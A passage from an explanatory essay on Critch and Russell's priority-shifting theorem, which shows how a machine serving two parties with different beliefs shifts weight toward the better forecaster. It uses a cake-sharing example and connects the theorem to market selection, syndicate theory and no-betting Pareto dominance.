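The agents talk until their remaining beliefs fit some common prior, and then continue as in Aaronson's setting. The first term covers the search for that prior. Each of the $N$ agents can rule out states at most about $D$ times, and each round of ruling out takes up to about $N$ messages.

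But talking can't resolve every difference in priors. Nayebi's argument relies on the claim that as long as agents disagree, one of them will soon receive a surprising message that rules something out. With settled priors about the cake, Alice and Bob have no private information left, so Alice can keep announcing 90% and Bob 10% without ruling out either colour. The procedure therefore helps only while the agents' messages still provide new information about the state of the world.

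The lower bounds hold for some priors and objectives, but real tasks may have structure that makes agreement easier. The bound containing $D\nu$ also covers only one family of procedures. However, the model assumes ideal conditions, with honest agents who want to agree, and Nayebi argued in a talk in June 2026 that anything inefficient under such conditions is best avoided in practice. According to the published paper, when agents have limited computing power and the number of states is large, samples will tend to miss the rare states where mistakes do the most harm.

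Nayebi advises agreeing on a small set of objectives and concentrating on the states that matter for safety. With two owners, $N$ is fixed at 2, but they can control the number of objectives $M$ and the number of states $D$. They need to compare beliefs only about facts that would change what they want the machine to do, so Alice and Bob can stop talking well before they agree completely. Both prefer the colour policy to halving only if each gives their own colour a probability above two thirds. Once their probabilities for the same colour are 60% and 40%, they should halve the cake, even though they still disagree.

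### Critch's doubts about real people

Critch said on the podcast AXRP that Aumann's assumptions are an important technical starting point but far from true of real people. He thinks a person's prior dates from before they met most of the people they will ever disagree with. People differ in genes, culture and education, and even educated adults may have had little contact with educated adults from other cultures, so he sees no reason to expect their priors to match.

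Aaronson takes an old reply to this from the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson. Two people whose priors differ had the same prior before whatever caused the difference, such as having different teachers, so the difference is really one of experience. Tracing differences back this way eventually leads to those present at conception, and it is hard to see why anyone should trust an opinion more because it came from their own genes. The reply is a good reason for Alice to hold her 90% less firmly. But she can't work out from it what number to hold instead, and she and Bob couldn't list most of the relevant experiences for each other.

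Critch doubts that people who disagree have common knowledge of their disagreement. When Filan objected that people often know perfectly well that they disagree, Critch gave the example of a debate about whether people should have privacy from AI systems. After some work, the two sides reduce it to a prediction about whether people without privacy will end up distressed, and they stop there, satisfied with their progress. But one side may count a racing mind and a little sweat as distress, and the other may not. In Critch's experience, a longer conversation always uncovers some confusion, miscommunication or difference in information, and both sides find that they were wrong about what they disagreed about.

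If the first doubt is right and people's priors differ, some disagreements will outlast any conversation, and the shared policy has to allow for them. If the second is right and people rarely have common knowledge of their disagreement, more conversation would resolve many disagreements that seem to come from different priors. The second doubt also applies to Critch's own 2017 model, which assumes that the parties have common knowledge of one another's posteriors. A footnote in that paper gives a weaker condition, a "persistent disagreement" that the machine cannot mediate.

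Neither Critch nor Filan thinks that people are really Bayesians. People change their minds by thinking harder, without observing anything new, and Filan suggested that someone can revise even their prior this way. Critch replied that doing so changes which Bayesian they are. A couple who have exchanged all their evidence may therefore still change their views if they work through its implications together.

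### Trading information for priority

So far, Alice and Bob have freely told each other what they know. Critch's 2017 paper lists information trade as an open problem, because a party with useful information may want something in return. If Alice knows that Bob has seen something she hasn't, she might accept a lower priority weight in exchange for hearing about it.

Suppose the robot has to order the cake from one of two bakeries, one of which is closed, and only Bob knows which. If the robot guesses and halves whatever it gets, Alice and Bob each expect 10. If Bob tells it where to go, halving gives each of them 20. But Bob could demand the whole cake half the time in return for telling. Alice would then expect 10, the same as without his help, and Bob would expect 25. This corresponds to lowering Alice's share of the weight to one third, where the robot is indifferent between halving the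 cake and giving it all to Bob. If Bob demands the whole cake less often than that, Alice does better than she would if the robot guessed. Bob's bargaining position is weakened by the fact that he also expects 10 instead of 20 if he keeps quiet.

Knowledge of the colour is different, because neither Alice nor Bob cares about the colour itself. Suppose Alice is at 90% and doesn't know that Bob has seen a sign of green. If he says nothing, they sign the colour policy, which he values at 27. If he tells her and she lowers her estimate enough that they split the cake equally, he gets 20. So Bob has reason to share or sell information that helps the robot get a cake, and to hide information that only helps him win the bet. Critch notes that giving priority to the better predictor makes sense only after the parties have had a chance to learn from each other. Otherwise it can reward Bob for hiding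 the sign he saw.

Critch suggests having each party state its posterior as a function of the other's, then looking for a pair of posteriors consistent with both statements. There may be more than one such pair. In the extreme case, if Alice and Bob each promise to adopt whatever the other believes, any shared probability from 0 to 100% is consistent.

### What to exchange, and when to stop

Before comparing probabilities, the parties should agree on what they are predicting, preferably something the machine will record. "The camera's red reading will exceed its green reading" leaves less room for misunderstanding than "the cake will look red", and much less than "people will be distressed".

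They should then exchange evidence as well as conclusions because, as with the two cards, people can agree while holding evidence that would change both their conclusions if they shared it. For each piece of evidence, they need to know where it came from and how much more likely it is under one answer than the other. Alice and Bob might each start at 50% for red, then get evidence that is nine times as likely if the answer is red, which takes each of them to 90%. If their evidence comes from separate sources, pooling it raises the odds to 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. If both are repeating the same baker's remark, they should stay at 90%.

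It also helps if each party says what it would have believed without the evidence. These starting points will be rough, but they show how much of the gap the evidence can explain. In the mixed case in the first table, exchanging signs brings Alice down to 75% and Bob up to 25%, and the remaining gap comes from their different priors. After that, the parties can take turns announcing revised figures and explaining any that haven't changed.

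The parties can reasonably call a disagreement persistent when each can state the other's evidence and reasoning to the other's satisfaction, another round of announcements moves neither of them by more than a margin they set beforehand, and the remaining gap would still change the policy. Even then, some misunderstanding may remain, and Critch would expect one to turn up eventually, so the parties may want to set a date to revisit the question.

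They should also ask whether an easy observation could resolve the disagreement before they sign. If they disagree about whether the camera tints its images, they can point it at a sheet of white paper. But if their priors are settled, neither may want to run the test. Each expects 27 from signing the colour policy now, but if the test resolves the question, they will share a belief and halve the cake, and each will get 20.

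## Computing the policies that cannot be improved for everyone

Suppose Alice and Bob have told each other everything, still give red 90% and 10%, and want a list of the policies worth bargaining over. If they agreed about the colour, Harsanyi's aggregation theorem would supply the list. In the form that Desai and colleagues use, it covers parties who share one set of beliefs about what every policy would lead to. For them, a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximises

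$$\mathbb{E}[\,w^1U^1+w^2U^2;\pi]$$

for some pair of weights that are at least zero, add up to 1 and never change. Alice and Bob would then only have to bargain over one number, her share of the weight, and a planner could do the rest.

When the parties have different beliefs, there is no single expectation to calculate. Critch derives its replacement using little more than basic facts about convex shapes and Bayes' rule.

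### Every efficient policy maximises a weighted sum

The derivation first lets the machine randomise between whole policies. Before acting, the machine draws a random number, uses it to pick one of two policies, and follows that policy for the entire run. If it picks $\pi$ with probability $p$ and $\pi'$ otherwise, then each party expects $p$ times what it expects from $\pi$, plus $1-p$ times what it expects from $\pi'$. This holds however much the parties disagree about the world, because they agree on $p$.

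Each policy can be plotted as a point, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. Mixing two policies in different proportions gives every point on the line segment between them. The attainable points therefore fill a convex polygon, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy.

If a policy is Pareto optimal in the weak sense, no attainable point lies both above it and to its right. It must sit on the upper-right edge of the polygon, and because the polygon has no dents, one can lay a straight line against that point with the whole polygon on one side. The slope of the line gives the weights. So every efficient policy maximises

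$$\sum_{j=1}^{2} w^j\,\mathbb{E}^j[U^j;\pi]$$

for some $w^1$ and $w^2$. The converse is easier: if another policy were better for both parties, it would also have a higher sum.

Critch and Russell state the same lemma for the strong form of Pareto optimality, which requires both weights to be above zero. If all the weight is on Alice and she values half a cake as much as a whole one, always giving her the whole cake maximises the weighted sum but is not strongly Pareto optimal.

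### One planner and a hidden coin

The sum still uses two sets of beliefs, but a standard planner accepts only one. To solve this, Critch defines a hypothetical world in which the sum is an ordinary expected utility.

In the invented world, somebody tosses a biased coin $B$ before the machine starts. With probability $w^1$ it lands on 1, and then the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts. With probability $w^2$ it lands on 2, and then the world works as Bob believes and only his utility counts. The coin stays as it fell for the whole run, and the machine never sees it. Any policy's expected utility in this world is

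$$\mathbb{P}(B=1)\,\mathbb{E}^1[U^1;\pi]+\mathbb{P}(B=2)\,\mathbb{E}^2[U^2;\pi]$$

which is the sum from before. Critch calls the invented world a POMDP mixture and writes it $w^1D^1+w^2D^2$. Its list of states is Alice's list followed by Bob's, each state carrying a label for the coin, so a new party adds its own states to the list and doesn't multiply what is already there. With more than two parties, the coin becomes a die.

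The definition by Desai and colleagues is a better basis for a program than Critch's formal definition, which multiplies the probability of every observation by $w^j$ as well. This appears to be a slip, because the probabilities would no longer add up to 1 and the starting weight would count again at each step.

The coin is a calculating device, and nobody has to believe in it. Believing in it literally would be odd, because it would mean that either Alice is right about how the world works and her wishes ought to prevail, or Bob is right on both counts. Critch grants that philosophers often regard mixing "is" and "ought" in this way as a kind of category mistake. He also speculates about why many people feel that observing the world can answer moral questions. Someone who was unconsciously striking a compromise between several outlooks might experience the shift from one to another as finding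 out what is right. Critch offers no evidence for this idea, and the theorem doesn't depend on it.

### How the weights move

The machine can now plan as a single decision-maker who is unsure how the coin fell. Its observations are evidence about that. By Bayes' rule, after the history $h_i$,

$$\mathbb{P}(B=j\mid h_i)=\frac{w^j\,\mathbb{P}^j(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))}{\sum_k w^k\,\mathbb{P}^k(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))}$$

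Here $o_{\le i}$ is everything the machine has observed so far and $a_{<i}$ is everything it has done. The "do" means that party $j$ takes the actions as given when assigning a probability to the observations. The policy's probability of choosing those actions doesn't matter, since both parties would multiply by the same number and it would cancel.

To pick its next action, the machine relies on a standard fact about planning, Bellman's principle of optimality: a plan is best overall if it makes the best choice from each point onwards, whatever happened earlier. The value of a choice $\alpha$ is what Alice expects from it times the probability that the coin shows 1, plus what Bob expects from it times the probability that it shows 2. The denominator above is the same for every $\alpha$, so the machine can ignore it. What remains is the priority-shifting theorem:

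$$\pi_i(\cdot\mid h_i)\in\operatorname*{argmax}_{\alpha}\ \sum_{j}\,w^j\,\mathbb{P}^j(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))\;\mathbb{E}^j[U^j\mid h_i;\,a_i\sim\alpha;\,\pi_{>i}]$$

where $\pi_{>i}$ is the policy for all later steps. One solves it backwards, starting from the last step.

The formula departs from a plain weighted sum in two ways. The machine judges how good an action is for each party by that party's own beliefs, updated on what the machine has seen. If Alice thinks the walk to the bakery takes ten minutes and Bob thinks thirty, the machine uses ten when it works out how the errand suits Alice and thirty for Bob, and never uses twenty. The machine also multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that the party gave to the observations. For two parties, the ratio of the current priority weights is

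$$\frac{w^1}{w^2}\times\frac{\mathbb{P}^1(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))}{\mathbb{P}^2(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))}$$

The party that predicted the observations better gains priority for everything it wants, including things unrelated to the prediction.

Critch states the theorem as an "if and only if" for every history, which is slightly too strong. A policy that satisfies the formula at every history is efficient, but an efficient policy only has to satisfy it at histories the policy can reach. If a robot never goes upstairs, its instructions for upstairs can be absurd without making anyone worse off. Critch and Russell note a related exception, that the policy "can be anything" where the probabilities in the formula are zero.

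### Solving the cake

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. If the robot sees red, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's becomes $0.9:0.1$. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores $0.9\times30=27$, halving it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3, so the robot gives it to Alice. If the robot sees green, it gives the cake to Bob for the same reason.

The robot gives the whole cake to a person whose share $s$ of the current weight is above two thirds, because $30s$ is then more than 20. If Alice and Bob had assigned red probabilities of 60% and 40%, seeing red would raise Alice's share only to 60%, and the robot would halve the cake whatever it saw.

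Working through every possible pair of starting weights with the original 90% and 10% gives the complete list that Alice and Bob wanted:

| Alice's starting weight | If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/19 (about 5%) | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 1/19 to 2/11 (5% to 18%) | Half each | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 2/11 to 9/11 (18% to 82%) | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
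| 9/11 to 18/19 (82% to 95%) | All to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 |
| Above 18/19 | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

The other four deterministic policies, including the obvious one of always halving, are worse for both people than the policy in the middle row.

The middle row covers a wide range of weights. If Alice demands 70% of the weight and Bob offers her 30%, their disagreement has no effect on what the robot does. On the boundary between two rows, the weight doesn't determine a single policy. At 9/11, the robot is indifferent between halving a green cake and giving it all to Bob, so any mixture of the two policies is efficient. Critch lists the choice of mixture as an open problem, since the parties may want a particular one.

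Unequal weights can also bring back a bet that equal weights rule out. Suppose Alice thinks red has a 60% chance, Bob thinks it has a 40% chance, and Alice's starting weight is 60%. Red raises her weight to about 69%, just enough for the robot to give her the whole cake. Green makes their weights equal, and the robot splits the cake in half. Under this policy, Alice expects a utility of 26 and Bob expects 12.

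### Why no fixed weight matches 27 each

Critch proves that a simpler machine can't get the same result by looking at the cake and then maximising $r$ times Alice's utility plus $1-r$ times Bob's, with the same $r$ for both colours.

If $r$ is below one third, this machine always gives the cake to Bob, and Alice gets 0. If $r$ is between one third and two thirds, it halves the cake, and each gets 20. Above two thirds, it gives the cake to Alice, and Bob gets 0. At exactly one third, it is indifferent between halving the cake and giving it all to Bob, so it could choose according to the cake's colour, for example by halving a red cake and giving Bob a green one. But Alice never gets more than half, so she can't expect more than 20. Likewise, Bob can't expect more than 20 when $r$ is exactly two thirds. Whatever $r$ is, at least one of them expects less than 27.

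Giving everything to Alice requires an $r$ of at least two thirds, and giving everything to Bob requires an $r$ of at most one third. The 27/27 policy does one or the other depending on the colour, so no single $r$ meets both requirements.

The efficient policy maximises a sum that puts fixed weights $w^1$ and $w^2$ on what each party expected before the run, but the weights on their interests during the run must change with what the machine observes. Once the machine has seen red, following the plan that maximised the sum means treating Alice's interests as nine times more important than Bob's. A machine that returned to the original weights after each observation would abandon the plan that both people preferred.

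### A bet that the machine settles

Critch and Russell compare the machine to someone who holds the stakes of a bet. Two people might disagree about whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, but the answer wouldn't normally affect what either of them does. If they bet $100 on it and ask a friend to arbitrate, the birth year matters to the friend, who has to give the money to whoever was right. The colour of the cake matters to the robot in the same way.

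The parties' probabilities determine the stakes of the bet. In another of Critch's examples, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. If the two start with equal weights and the Horsemen appear, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's becomes $0.9:0.2$, or 4.5 to 1 in Alice's favor. If the Horsemen don't appear, it becomes $0.1:0.8$, or 8 to 1 in Bob's favor. As Critch puts the theorem, a policy isn't yet Pareto optimal as long as the machine could settle some further bet that both parties would like to make. The theorem doesn't show that people should want such bets from a machine, since both sets of beliefs can't be right.

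A machine that follows an efficient policy will sometimes make an extra effort to find out which party was right. Suppose the cake robot could save effort by dividing the cake without looking at it. The best it could then do for both people is halve the cake, which gives each of them 20 units of utility. If it looks, each of them expects 27. So in advance, each would give up almost 7 units to have the robot check a colour that neither of them cares about.

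### Why each side expects to gain priority

Both people look forward to the robot's observation, and one can calculate by how much. When the machine observes $o$, the logarithm of the weight ratio changes by $\log(\mathbb{P}^1(o)/\mathbb{P}^2(o))$. Alice's own forecast of that change, averaged over what she thinks the robot will see, is

$$\sum_o \mathbb{P}^1(o)\log\frac{\mathbb{P}^1(o)}{\mathbb{P}^2(o)}=\mathrm{KL}(\mathbb{P}^1\,\|\,\mathbb{P}^2)$$

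This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one forecast is from another. It is never negative, and is zero only if the two forecasts are the same. Bob, using his own forecast, expects the ratio to move his way by $\mathrm{KL}(\mathbb{P}^2\,\|\,\mathbb{P}^1)$. For the cake, both divergences are $0.8\times\ln 9$, about 1.76, which corresponds to a typical shift of nearly 6 to 1. With beliefs of 60% and 40%, both would be about 0.08, a typical shift of 8%.

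Alice expects her share of the weight to average 82% after the robot looks, and Bob expects it to average 18%. The logarithm matters here because Bob's expected value for the plain ratio of Alice's weight to his own is $0.1\times9+0.9\times\tfrac19=1$, which is no change. His 10% chance of a ninefold loss offsets his 90% chance of a ninefold gain.

What actually happens depends on the true probabilities $p$. Over a long series of independent observations, the logarithm of the ratio drifts towards Alice at an average rate of

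$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\mathbb{P}^2)-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\mathbb{P}^1)$$

per observation. If 60% of cakes turned out to look red, Alice's 90% would be a poor forecast, but Bob's 10% would be worse and she would end up with nearly all the priority. The theorem rewards a party for being less wrong than the other, on whatever the machine happens to observe.

### The frozen lake

Desai and colleagues built and tested a small machine of this kind in a modified version of FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent moves north, south, east or west across a grid towards a goal. Their version has two kinds of goal. Party 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move takes it in the chosen direction. Party 2 wants the agent to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of taking it to the wrong neighbouring square.

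The agent always sees its own position and is unsure only of how the hidden coin fell, so a policy has to specify a move for every combination of position and weight on party 1. Because there are infinitely many possible weights, Desai and colleagues used point-based value iteration, which works out good plans for a finite set of beliefs (331 in this case) and uses those plans for the beliefs in between.

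In a world without slipping, where party 1 is right, the agent first set off towards goal 2 in the top right corner. Every move succeeded, and each success shifted some weight to party 1. After eight moves, the agent turned downwards and went to goal 1. When the same policy was run on slippery ice, the agent slipped on its first move, party 1's weight fell to zero, and the agent went to goal 2.

In the two runs, party 1 gives a successful move a probability of 1 and party 2 gives it 0.8, so each success multiplies the odds in party 1's favour by $1/0.8=1.25$. Eight successes multiply them by $1.25^8$, or about 6. If the two parties had started with equal weight, party 1 would have had 86% of the weight at the turn. A slip multiplies the odds by $0/0.2=0$, so party 1's weight stays at zero however many successes follow.

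In the runs, an off-the-shelf approximate planner produced the behaviour that the theorem describes, on one small grid with two invented parties. The runs don't test the theorem, which has a proof, or how real owners would react, although Desai and colleagues did calculate what the losing party would expect at each stage.

The change in the second run is sudden because party 1 was absolutely certain that there would be no slip. If it had allowed a 1% chance of slipping, one slip would have cut its odds by a factor of 20, and it would have needed about 14 successes to make up the loss. With an allowance of 0.01%, it would have needed about 34. Two versions of party 1 that would seem equally confident in conversation can fare very differently under a shared policy.

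### The same rule in markets

Economists had already found this pattern. They had long argued that traders in financial markets who forecast well grow richer, so prices come to reflect their forecasts. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) traces this argument to Chicago economists of the 1950s and 1960s and notes that nobody had formally checked it until recently.

Blume and Easley (2006) give a simple case in *The Market Organism*. In each period one of two states occurs, and traders can buy two securities, each of which pays out in a different state. The traders have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, and each divides savings between the securities in proportion to the probabilities he or she gives the states. When a state occurs, the ratio of any two traders' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave that state. The priority weights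 follow the same rule. The price of each security is the wealth-weighted average of the traders' probabilities for its state, and it changes as a single Bayesian's forecast would.

The rule doesn't depend on trading. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves that in any Pareto optimal allocation of consumption, only beliefs and patience determine who survives, meaning whose consumption doesn't dwindle to nothing. A complete market, in which people can trade on every possible event, produces such an allocation. If the market is incomplete, the result can fail. In one example that *The Market Organism* mentions, an over-optimistic trader saves too much and ends up dominating. The equivalent for a shared machine would be a disagreement about something the machine can't observe, because its policy can't depend on that and so can't settle a bet about it.

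Patience enters through what Blume and Easley call the survival index,

$$\log\beta_i-\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho^i)$$

where $\beta_i$ is the factor by which trader $i$ discounts each further period, $\rho$ the true probabilities and $\rho^i$ the trader's own. Anyone whose index is below the highest vanishes in the long run. An accurate but impatient trader can lose to a patient one with worse beliefs. Suppose red really comes up 90% of the time. A trader who knows this and has a discount factor of 0.90 has an index of about −0.105. One who thinks red comes up 80% of the time but has a discount factor of 0.95 has an index of about −0.088, and outlasts the first. In Critch's formula, discounting is part of the utility function $U^j$, so the priority weights wouldn't show this effect. The impatient owner would still get less and less of what the machine produces.

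Blume and Easley also looked at ties, where two traders are equally patient and equally far from the truth. Neither trader vanishes. The log of the ratio of their shares wanders up and down without settling, and each trader repeatedly comes close to having everything. Suppose Alice and Bob's robot divided a new cake each day, they stuck to 90% and 10%, and half of the cakes looked red. Under a policy that both had thought excellent at the start, the robot would give every cake to Alice for long spells and every cake to Bob for equally long ones.

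Attitudes to risk don't affect survival in these models, but *Market selection in large economies* (2019) found that they do when each trader is a vanishingly small part of the economy. This exception barely applies to two governments sharing one machine, though it could matter for a system with millions of owners.

### Syndicates that pass for one person

An older line of work examines whether a group can count as one principal. In *The theory of syndicates*, Wilson (1968) asked when people who share risks efficiently but hold different beliefs will choose between joint ventures as one person would.

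A group that shares efficiently sometimes behaves like a single person. Suppose Alice and Bob have logarithmic utility for money and equal weights, and share a venture whose proceeds depend on the colour of the cake. The efficient rule gives Alice 90% of the proceeds on red and 10% on green. With those shares, the weighted sum of their utilities ranks ventures as one person would who had logarithmic utility and thought red 50% likely. *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1981) works through a similar example, then changes one member's utility to a square root, after which the group no longer behaves like any single person.

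Averaging two people's probabilities can therefore sometimes be right, even though neither believes the average. But the imaginary person only chooses the venture. Dividing the proceeds is still a bet on the colour, and a machine that also used the 50% figure to divide them would split everything equally and lose what both people hoped to gain.

A group whose members have different beliefs can act as one person if, in each state, every member's share is a linear function of the total. Wilson thought this condition was also necessary, but *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) showed that it isn't. In a counterexample from the 1981 version, two members have logarithmic utilities, and the third has a square-root utility and beliefs that are the average of the other two's. The three act as one person although their shares aren't linear. Linear sharing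 is necessary only if every possible subgroup must also be able to act as one. Most of what a household robot or a defence system does can't be shared out like money, so its owners can't assume that they could act as one person.

Wilson's *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (1967) even covers decisions made in sequence. It derives an efficient policy for a syndicate that pays dividends over time, in a special case where the members' beliefs and attitudes to risk combine by explicit formulas. Critch and Russell cite none of this literature, and the principle that efficiency shifts resources towards the better forecaster is older than their theorem. Their theorem is more general than these economic models because the machine's actions can change both the world and what the machine observes, and because a party's utility can be any function of the whole course of events.

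### What the calculation requires

The machine needs a complete model from each party of how probable every observation is after every course of action and how good every outcome is. Critch thinks a machine will have to learn both the beliefs and the utilities, because people find them so hard to write down, and leaves the method for future work. The scale of the utilities also matters. If Alice doubled all her utilities, her preferences would be the same, but a starting weight of one half would count for twice as much. Equal weights are meaningful in the cake example only because both people's utilities run from 0 to 30.

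The next step is to solve the mixture POMDP. The number of possible histories grows very fast, and with four actions and two possible observations it reaches about $3\times10^{17}$ by the twentieth step. If utilities add up step by step, the machine can replace the full history with its probabilities for the coin and the current state, as the agent on the ice did with a single number. With realistic lists of states, even this requires approximation. To see the whole range of efficient policies, the parties must also repeat the calculation for many weights. Researchers already had methods for planning with several objectives, including some that approximate the solutions for every weighting, but according to Critch and Russell, none allowed a different set of beliefs for each objective.

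The parties should also avoid giving any possible observation a probability of zero. Blume and Easley assume that no trader does this, because such a trader would vanish from the market anyway and can be left out from the start. A government negotiating over a shared system can't accept losing its influence that way, so it would want to reserve a little probability for everything the machine might report and consider carefully how much. If both parties give zero to the same observation and it occurs, both terms in the formula are zero, every action ties for best, and the theorem places no limit on what the machine does next. To prevent that, at least one party with some weight must have given the observation a nonzero probability.

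## Deciding whether the policy may bet on the parties' disagreements

Alice and Bob both prefer the colour policy (red cakes to her, green ones to him) to halving the cake, since each expects a utility of 27 from it and 20 from halving. They agree only because she thinks the cake is 90% likely to be red and he thinks it is 10% likely, so at least one of them must be badly wrong. A designer has to decide whether this kind of agreement is a good enough reason to build the policy.

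### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Philippe Mongin, an economist and philosopher, called this spurious unanimity, meaning that people agree on a choice but the beliefs behind it can't all be right. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) explain his argument in *A Case for Incomplete Markets* with the pedestrian mall in Ithaca, New York. Half the town wants to renovate it because they expect crowds of tourists and more business. The other half wants to renovate it because they expect a more pleasant town centre without extra crowds. Everyone supports the project, but after enough public meetings, everyone also knows that half the town will be unhappy with the result, and they disagree only about which half. Mongin concluded that claims about people's welfare must take account of why they hold their preferences.

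*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each gives winning a utility of 1, calling it off 0, and losing, which is fatal, −5. Each man therefore prefers to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above five sixths (about 83%), and each puts his own chance at 85% or more. If they shared any belief about who would win, their expected utilities from fighting would add up to −4, so at least one of them would back out. The paper argues that the men's agreement gives society no reason to approve of the duel, but it doesn't argue that anyone should stop it.

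Differences in taste don't raise this problem. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) compares two mathematically identical trades. In the first, someone who prefers apples swaps a banana for an apple with someone who prefers bananas. In the second, two people bet a dollar each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. One puts the probability at two thirds and the other at one third. An onlooker has no reason to talk the first pair out of their swap, because neither is mistaken about which fruit they like, but at least one of the bettors has the probability wrong.

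Some theorists reject this distinction. They treat a person's probabilities as only part of a mathematical summary of that person's choices, so they think a probability can't be mistaken any more than a taste can. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler accept that this view is coherent and that their argument is useless to anyone who holds it. They reply that people consult experts about probabilities and criticise other people's probabilities, but rarely do either with tastes. The view is also hard to defend for a shared machine, because the machine's observations will show which owner forecast better.

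### The no-betting test

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler propose a stricter standard, no-betting Pareto dominance. A change from policy $\pi'$ to policy $\pi$ meets it if every party that the change affects prefers $\pi$ by its own beliefs, and if there is also at least one set of probabilities $\mathbb{P}^0$ by which all of them would prefer it. For every affected party $j$,

$$\mathbb{E}^{j}[U^{j};\pi]>\mathbb{E}^{j}[U^{j};\pi']\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}^{0}[U^{j};\pi]>\mathbb{E}^{0}[U^{j};\pi']$$

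The first inequality uses each party's own probabilities. The second uses $\mathbb{P}^0$ for everyone, and $\mathbb{P}^0$ doesn't have to be anyone's actual belief.

Switching from halving the cake to the colour policy fails the test. Alice gains from the switch only if the probability of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third, so there is no single belief under which both would expect to gain. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler prove that pure bets, which move money between people whose wealth was certain beforehand and who don't enjoy risk for its own sake, always fail the test.

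The test allows deals between people who disagree if the deal doesn't depend on the disagreement. In one example, Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of making $10 million, but she won't risk the $1 million it needs. Barry, an investor, thinks the chance is only 30%. He puts up the money in return for half the profit, and by his own estimate he expects to gain $0.8 million on average. Both would still want the deal if he shared her 90% estimate, so it passes. Similarly, a shared machine could protect a cautious owner from a risk that a bolder owner is willing to bear.

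A designer can check whether a suitable $\mathbb{P}^0$ exists without knowing what anyone believes, which is useful if the parties might misstate their beliefs. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler prove that one exists exactly when, for every weighting of the affected parties, the change raises the weighted sum of their utilities in at least one state. With a weight of one half on each party, changing from halving to the colour policy lowers the sum from 20 to 15 in both states, so no suitable $\mathbb{P}^0$ exists.

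Accepting such a change also lets outsiders exploit the parties' disagreement. Anyone who sees Alice and Bob give up halving for the colour policy can infer that she thinks the probability of red is above two thirds and he thinks it is below one third. An outsider could then offer each of them a side bet that pays $9 for a correct guess of the colour and costs $11 for a wrong one. If they don't mind small risks, Alice will bet on red and Bob on green, and the outsider will make $2 whichever colour comes up. A second theorem in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* shows that whenever people accept a trade in money that fails the test, an outsider can design such a bet without knowing their exact probabilities.

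Failing the test removes only the argument that halving is wasteful, so halving is again worth bargaining over. The colour policy is still worth bargaining over too, because no other policy is better for both people by their own beliefs. They need some other reason to choose between the two.

The test is also lenient. In another example from Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, Abigail and Bart can each keep 2 units of income or put them into a joint project. The project returns 3 to Abigail and nothing to Bart in one state, the reverse in a second, and 4 to each in a third. Abigail is certain of the first state and Bart of the second. The project passes the test because of the third state, which neither thinks possible. A negotiator could make almost any bet pass by adding a bonus for an event that nobody expects.

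Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong avoid this by considering only the parties' own beliefs and averages of them. They call an arrangement inefficient if, for every one of these beliefs, some alternative would be better for everyone. The colour policy is inefficient by this definition. If Alice and Bob both put the chance at 50%, halving the cake is better for both. If they both put it at 90%, the colour policy is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob, while giving Alice the whole cake 70% of the time and halving it otherwise is worth 27 to her and 6 to him. But this restriction assumes that the truth lies between the parties' beliefs, and Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler answer that once people disagree, they may all be wrong.

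Both standards also assume that each party has definite probabilities. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the no-betting test may be too narrow for people without them.

### Why one set of beliefs and tastes can't respect every agreement

A designer generally can't avoid the question by giving the machine its own probabilities and utility function and requiring only that it respect every preference all the parties share, as Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995) proved. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, states Mongin's result as follows. If the parties and the group all maximise expected utility, and the group respects every unanimous preference, then the group's preferences must be those of one party, unless all the parties have the same beliefs or the same utility function.

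The cake shows why. To respect every unanimous preference, the machine has to maximise a weighted sum of what Alice and Bob expect. With equal weights, and leaving out the common factor of one half, outcomes count as follows:

$$\text{on red: } 0.9\,U^1+0.1\,U^2\qquad\text{on green: } 0.1\,U^1+0.9\,U^2$$

A single person has one utility function. The probability of a colour can scale that function, but can't change how much one outcome is worth relative to another. Here, the colour does change the relative worth of outcomes. Choosing other starting weights doesn't remove this effect unless one weight is zero, in which case the machine serves only one person.

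The impossibility theorems assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Critch's hidden coin avoids them because, in his imaginary world, the utility of each division depends on how the coin fell. The machine can therefore respect every unanimous preference, including the spurious ones, so the hidden coin doesn't answer Mongin's objection.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep the single set of beliefs and tastes but weaken the requirement to respect agreement. Their restricted Pareto condition applies only when all the parties assign the same probabilities to everything that affects the choice. They prove that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions, and its probabilities a weighted sum of the parties' probabilities. For example, a robot that gives red 50% and weights Alice's and Bob's utilities equally meets the condition, and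 it halves the cake.

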